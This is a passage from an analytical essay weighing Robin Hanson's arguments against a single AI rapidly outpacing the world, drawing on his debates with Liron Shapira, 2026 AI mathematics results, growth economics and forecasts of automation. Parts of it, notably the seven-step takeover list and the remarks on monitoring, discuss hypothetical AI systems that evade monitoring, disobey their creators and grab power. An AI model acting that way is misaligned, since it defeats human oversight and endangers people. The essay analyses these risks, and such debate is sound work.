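Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on LLMs too, but the lesson of AlphaGo Zero may not carry over to general systems because the starting point is different. Rewards can strengthen only what a system sometimes gets right. Two random Go players still produce a winner every game, so a system can start learning immediately. A program picking at random from 50,000 word fragments would produce a particular ten-fragment answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Pretraining on human text raises the odds enough for rewards to be useful.

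In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much reinforcement learning can add to a pretrained model. It rewarded the model mainly for reaching correct answers, without giving it worked examples, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. Later that year, researchers at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. Reinforcement learning seemed mostly to have made the models more reliable at things they could already do. However, a team at Nvidia found that longer training led to solutions the original model never reached in any number of tries. Both teams used models that were small by 2026 standards, so the results may differ for the leading systems.

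### The mathematics of 2026

Models have since gone well beyond what people had written. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer in *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Only a few years earlier, people were mocking the leading models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

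These results still draw on human content. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a response from the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. The model needed the papers, but it also used them in ways that the people who knew them best had not found. It is hard to say how much of this ability came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning, partly because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

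Mathematics is a weak test of how AI will do in a hospital or a factory, because proofs are so easy to check. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A failed proof uses some computing time, and the model can start again. OpenAI released nothing on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. This did no harm to the other results, but a hospital can't set aside most of its patients.

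Theorems also belong near the top of Lenat's hierarchy of knowledge, far from the local details that a factory depends on. Their practical value can take time to appear. A few days after OpenAI's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of the results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

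Hanson can therefore accept AI's results in mathematics without changing his view much, since he has always expected AI to do well where examples are plentiful or a computer can generate them. But the exception he made for narrow tools in 2017 now has to cover research in most branches of mathematics. Unless he says in advance which kinds of work will be hard for AI because it lacks content, he could extend the exception to almost any success.

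## Why does Hanson still doubt that one AI could race ahead of the world?

Since 2023, Hanson has argued mainly from the history of economic growth that one AI is unlikely to race ahead of the world. He could keep that argument even if LLMs had shown that he was completely wrong about how minds get their knowledge.

Hanson presented his doubt to Hanania as a matter of prior probability, meaning the odds to give a claim before looking at its details. The world economy is huge and has grown fairly steadily. An innovation usually makes a modest difference to one region or industry, and any one organisation is a tiny part of the whole. In the foom story, a venture too small to notice outgrows everything else before anyone can react, and its goals change greatly along the way. Hanson said this "just doesn't happen". The largest innovations he can name are those behind the arrival of humans, farming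 and industry, and he thinks each sped up the whole world economy rather than one small part of it.

Hanson has only three past accelerations to go on. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from few cases, adds one imaginary case of each kind, here one local and one not. If none of the three accelerations was local, the rule gives a one in five chance that the next one will be. Hanson can argue for a lower chance by pointing to the many smaller innovations that never let one firm take over, but none of those was as large as the three accelerations.

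Whether all three were shared is also debatable. Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, pointed out that only the human world had sped up. Apes lost their habitat, and horses dropped out of the economy once people no longer needed them for transport. Hanson had conceded something similar in 2008, saying that the first species to cross the threshold of culture kept all the gains. If the arrival of humans counts as local, Laplace's rule gives a two-in-five chance that the next one will be local too. Hanson replied to Shapira that other species were very bad at monitoring threats and coordinating against them, whereas people have institutions for this. That difference is real, but it helps only if the institutions act in time.

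### Firms as superintelligences

Hanson often points out that people already live among superintelligences, namely corporations. Walmart can do far more than any individual, and a company designing an advert is much better at persuading customers than customers are at resisting it. Companies constantly try to improve themselves, but they improve slowly, and competition keeps their behaviour tolerable. Hanson expects something similar with AIs. A single all-powerful AI could do as it liked, but one among a million equals would have to avoid angering the others.

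Shapira answered that corporations are only mildly superintelligent, because they can't do more than their employees' brains allow. He has in mind an AI that could copy itself a billion times, with each copy better than the best human at everything. A reader of *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* added that the AIs might cooperate, since tens of millions of people can form a single state. The comparison with firms is reassuring largely because firms consist of people and need people's labour and money, so it would be much less reassuring if AIs did most of the work.

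Hanson also argues that investors already look for whatever they can improve most cheaply, so the growth we see is what the world gets when everyone is trying hard. In his view, an extra dollar earns about the same return wherever it goes. He told Hanania that a fund buying shares in the companies with the smartest staff would not beat other funds, and he took this as a sign that intelligence is not a special route to growth.

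This last step doesn't work. If smart employees make a company more productive, its share price already reflects that, so the fund would earn ordinary returns even if intelligence mattered enormously. We can also infer little from equal returns on today's investments about one that nobody has yet been able to make. Hanson's argument is stronger when he says that someone would first have to find a much easier way of doing something very important, and that this is rare.

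Hanson's claim about faster thinking has the weakness described earlier, that extra researchers duplicate each other's work and a faster researcher doesn't. He added that computer speed isn't central to economists' growth models. But economists built those models for economies in which people do the thinking, and his own forecast depends on that changing.

### A shared acceleration

Hanson does expect AI to change the rate of economic growth. In his March 2023 post, he wrote that the world economy would probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. Another such transition could follow within a year or two. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (Shapira, 2023) quotes and answers much of the post.

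An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows about 4.7% a year. In the 2024 debate, Hanson put the new doubling time at two months, which would make the economy 64 times larger every year.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson explained where such a number could come from. Most factories take only a few months to make goods worth as much as the factory itself. If factories could make everything they need, the economy could already double every few months. But factories also need workers, and the human population takes decades to double. Once factories can make AIs that do the workers' jobs as cheaply, population growth will no longer limit the economy in this way.

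Hanson expects the growth to be shared because the parts of an economy depend on each other. Some places have grown faster than the world for a while, but the world as a whole has had the longest runs of growth. An AI that designs a better chip still needs someone to mine the materials, build the plant and supply the electricity, and those suppliers have other customers. A runaway project would also have to stop everyone else from using its key innovation while it grew, and manage enormous internal coordination problems.

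Shapira replied that a superintelligent AI could build its own economy from scratch and would coordinate itself easily. His argument that ideas would spread almost instantly inside one giant AI also applies here.

This is a good point about a system whose parts share what they learn, but today's models only partly fit that description. A thousand copies of an LLM start out with identical knowledge, but what one copy learns on a job reaches the others only if that copy writes it down or the developer trains it into the next version. That is still much quicker than training a thousand new employees. So a company with many AI workers could spread ideas internally faster than its rivals could copy them, which would help it pull ahead.

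In a 2023 reply, Shapira also questioned whether Hanson was justified in extrapolating from past transitions at all. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, people would work out the bomb's effects rather than point out that past changes of economic era took much longer than an explosion. In the comments, someone who was evidently Hanson complained that Shapira had no other basis for estimating rates and was only appealing to uncertainty. The bomb example works because physicists understand bombs. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much faster an AI would improve itself as it became more capable, so even a rough trend is some use.

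### Seven assumptions

Hanson still puts the chance of a foom disaster below 1%. When Shapira announced their debate, he gave his own figure for doom as roughly 50%. Hanson gets his low number by listing what has to go wrong. As Shapira summarised it, the list has seven items:

1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. Its abilities improve across many domains.
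4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It doesn't obey its creators or any other humans.
6. Its values have moved away from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices and opposes its grab for power.

To illustrate, Shapira supposed that the seven items were independent and that each had a 50% chance. The chance of all seven is then 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. The 50% figures are Shapira's, not Hanson's.

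Shapira called this a known trick, since one can make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. He gave an opposite list, in which people are safe only if AI labs have excellent security, regulators can pause AI at the right moments, and so on. But the lists aren't equivalent, because the disaster requires every item on Hanson's list, while one good safeguard might be enough to prevent it.

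Shapira's objection about independence is better. If a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals its makers don't share, monitoring has probably already failed somewhere. Hanson accepted the logic but asked what event would make all these things happen together. Shapira answered that intelligence is a single quantity, the ability to reach whatever goal one has, and that the right algorithm could raise it far above the human level within one system.

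A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Shapira is right about intelligence. If he is right, each of the seven items has a 90% chance, and if he is wrong, each has a 10% chance. Each item alone still has a 50% chance. But the chance of all seven is now about 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or 24%, which is thirty times higher. With 80% and 20% instead, the chance of all seven is about 10%.

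With the 90% and 10% figures, the total stays below 1% only if the chance that Shapira is right about intelligence is below about 2%. So Hanson's estimate depends mainly on how confident he is that Shapira is wrong about this, and dividing the scenario into seven parts adds little.

But Shapira's idea doesn't explain the whole list. Very high intelligence would make it easier for an AI to improve broadly, escape monitoring and defeat its rivals, but it gives no obvious reason for the AI's values to change. Still, some of the items are weaker obstacles than they look. The fifth and sixth overlap, and an AI could have had the wrong values from the start. The fourth is nearly certain, since developers now build agents on purpose. Treating the fourth as certain and the fifth and sixth as one leaves five items at 50% each, for a combined probability of about 3% even if they are independent.

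On monitoring, Hanson asked Hanania to imagine a program that schedules cabs while secretly planning to take over the world. He asked where the plan would be, since the programmers run variations of the program and read its code. That is a fair question about ordinary software, but in a neural network the plan could be somewhere among billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

One commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objected that Shapira kept using the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners hadn't noticed its growth before it became superintelligent. Another replied that the explanation didn't require superintelligence, because companies in 2023 had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous and nothing like a circuit breaker to stop a training run that passed some limit. This reply assumes ordinary carelessness, which is much less exotic than an AI that outwits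 its makers from the beginning.

### Jobs as a warning

Hanson would rather watch for trouble than try to prevent it in the abstract. He told Shapira that the measure he cares about most is the share of jobs that AI or other automation can do more cheaply than people. If that share began to rise much faster, he would expect more money to flow to the firms supplying the automation and to the infrastructure behind it, and he would look closely at where this was happening.

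By this measure he thinks AI has a very long way to go. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away. On The Cognitive Revolution he and Labenz discussed a range of 60 to 90 years, and in 2024 he told Shapira it was "not at all crazy" that people would still do some jobs better in 2100. He made his most precise forecast when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, giving a median date of about 2150. He was pretty sure that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He based this on how the world economy's income is divided. Far more goes to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI, whose share had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

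We can't infer much from a low share without knowing how fast it is growing. If AI earned 0.01% of all pay, its share would need to double twelve times to reach 41%. If the share doubled every decade, that would take 120 years, which is close to Hanson's date. If it doubled every year, it would take twelve.

Other forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than Hanson does. Ege Erdil, a researcher whom Patel (2026) presented as the more cautious of two guests in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. These definitions differ from Hanson's, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than a century. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters underestimated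 progress over the 18 months to October 2026, and that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated it most.

The best direct test of AI on paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) still described AI as failing at over 95% of remote freelance projects. It mentioned evidence from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that a model can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, but presented new MIT research as overturning that view. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude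 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

American employment has barely reacted to AI. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers usually lay off each month. Goldman also estimated that data centre construction employed 319,000 more people than the trend would predict. So the infrastructure spending that Hanson said to look for is visible, but there is little sign of job losses.

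This partly supports Hanson, who has long said that tests are a poor guide to economic effects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also calls predicting automation from benchmarks fundamentally flawed. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with a median of 2150. Firms take time to reorganise work around a new tool, so the employment figures for late 2026 partly reflect what AI could do a year or more earlier.

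Shapira objects that such figures will warn us too late. He compared people today to the Tasmanian tiger, which humans had driven to extinction by 1936. Even if the tigers had noticed the Industrial Revolution, they would have had only a few decades to respond, while evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years. People can respond faster than that, and Hanson expects the change to take about five years rather than a weekend. But a simpler problem with watching jobs is that if AI took over AI research inside one company, it would replace at most a few thousand people, which would hardly show up in national statistics.

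### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A better early warning of foom would be a company's AI speeding up that company's research. The public evidence from 2026 is mixed, and some of it comes from the same company.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model capability had risen steadily. The company credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind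 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

These statements can both be true. Research may get harder as the easy improvements run out, so AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stays the same. Speeding up one part of the work also speeds up the whole only so much. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 73% as long, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. This fits Hanson's picture of growth, in which many things have to improve together. The limit disappears if AI learns to do the other 70% too.

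The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that could happen soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Hanson should care most about this kind of evidence, but it covers only one company, and going from a modest speed-up to an explosion still requires a forecast.

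Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion remain, though few share Hanson's odds. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cited a September article in which Ramez Naam argued that no explosion was imminent. Erdil told Patel that there was about a 20% chance before 2029 of an explosion producing AIs more competent than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needed a plan either way. An explosion in their sense need not be local, so Hanson could accept much of what they say about speed and still doubt that one AI would race ahead of all the others.

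### A close race

Events in late 2026 give Hanson's doubt some support. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about six weeks after OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2. Rivals have kept catching up, much as Hanson would expect in a field where people change employers and ideas leak.

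The gaps can still be large for a while. In Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index, the previous OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, half of Claude Fable 5.2's score. Public rankings cover only released models, so they can't show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are.

Hanson's own forecast also makes a small gap between companies less reassuring than it seems. Suppose one company is always six months ahead of the next. If abilities double every fifteen years, the leader is about 2% better. If they double every two months, the same lead makes it eight times better. To stay within a factor of two, rivals would have to copy its advances within two months. Employees who change jobs and researchers who read each other's papers may not spread advances that quickly, although AIs could speed up the copying too.

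A company eight times better than its nearest rival would still be far from more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The leader would still need chips, electricity and customers, and its suppliers could sell to its rivals. But Hanson based his prior on the history of small ventures that nobody had noticed, and the leading AI companies are now large and closely watched. Their size makes secret growth harder, but it also means they would need to grow less before they could dominate everyone else.
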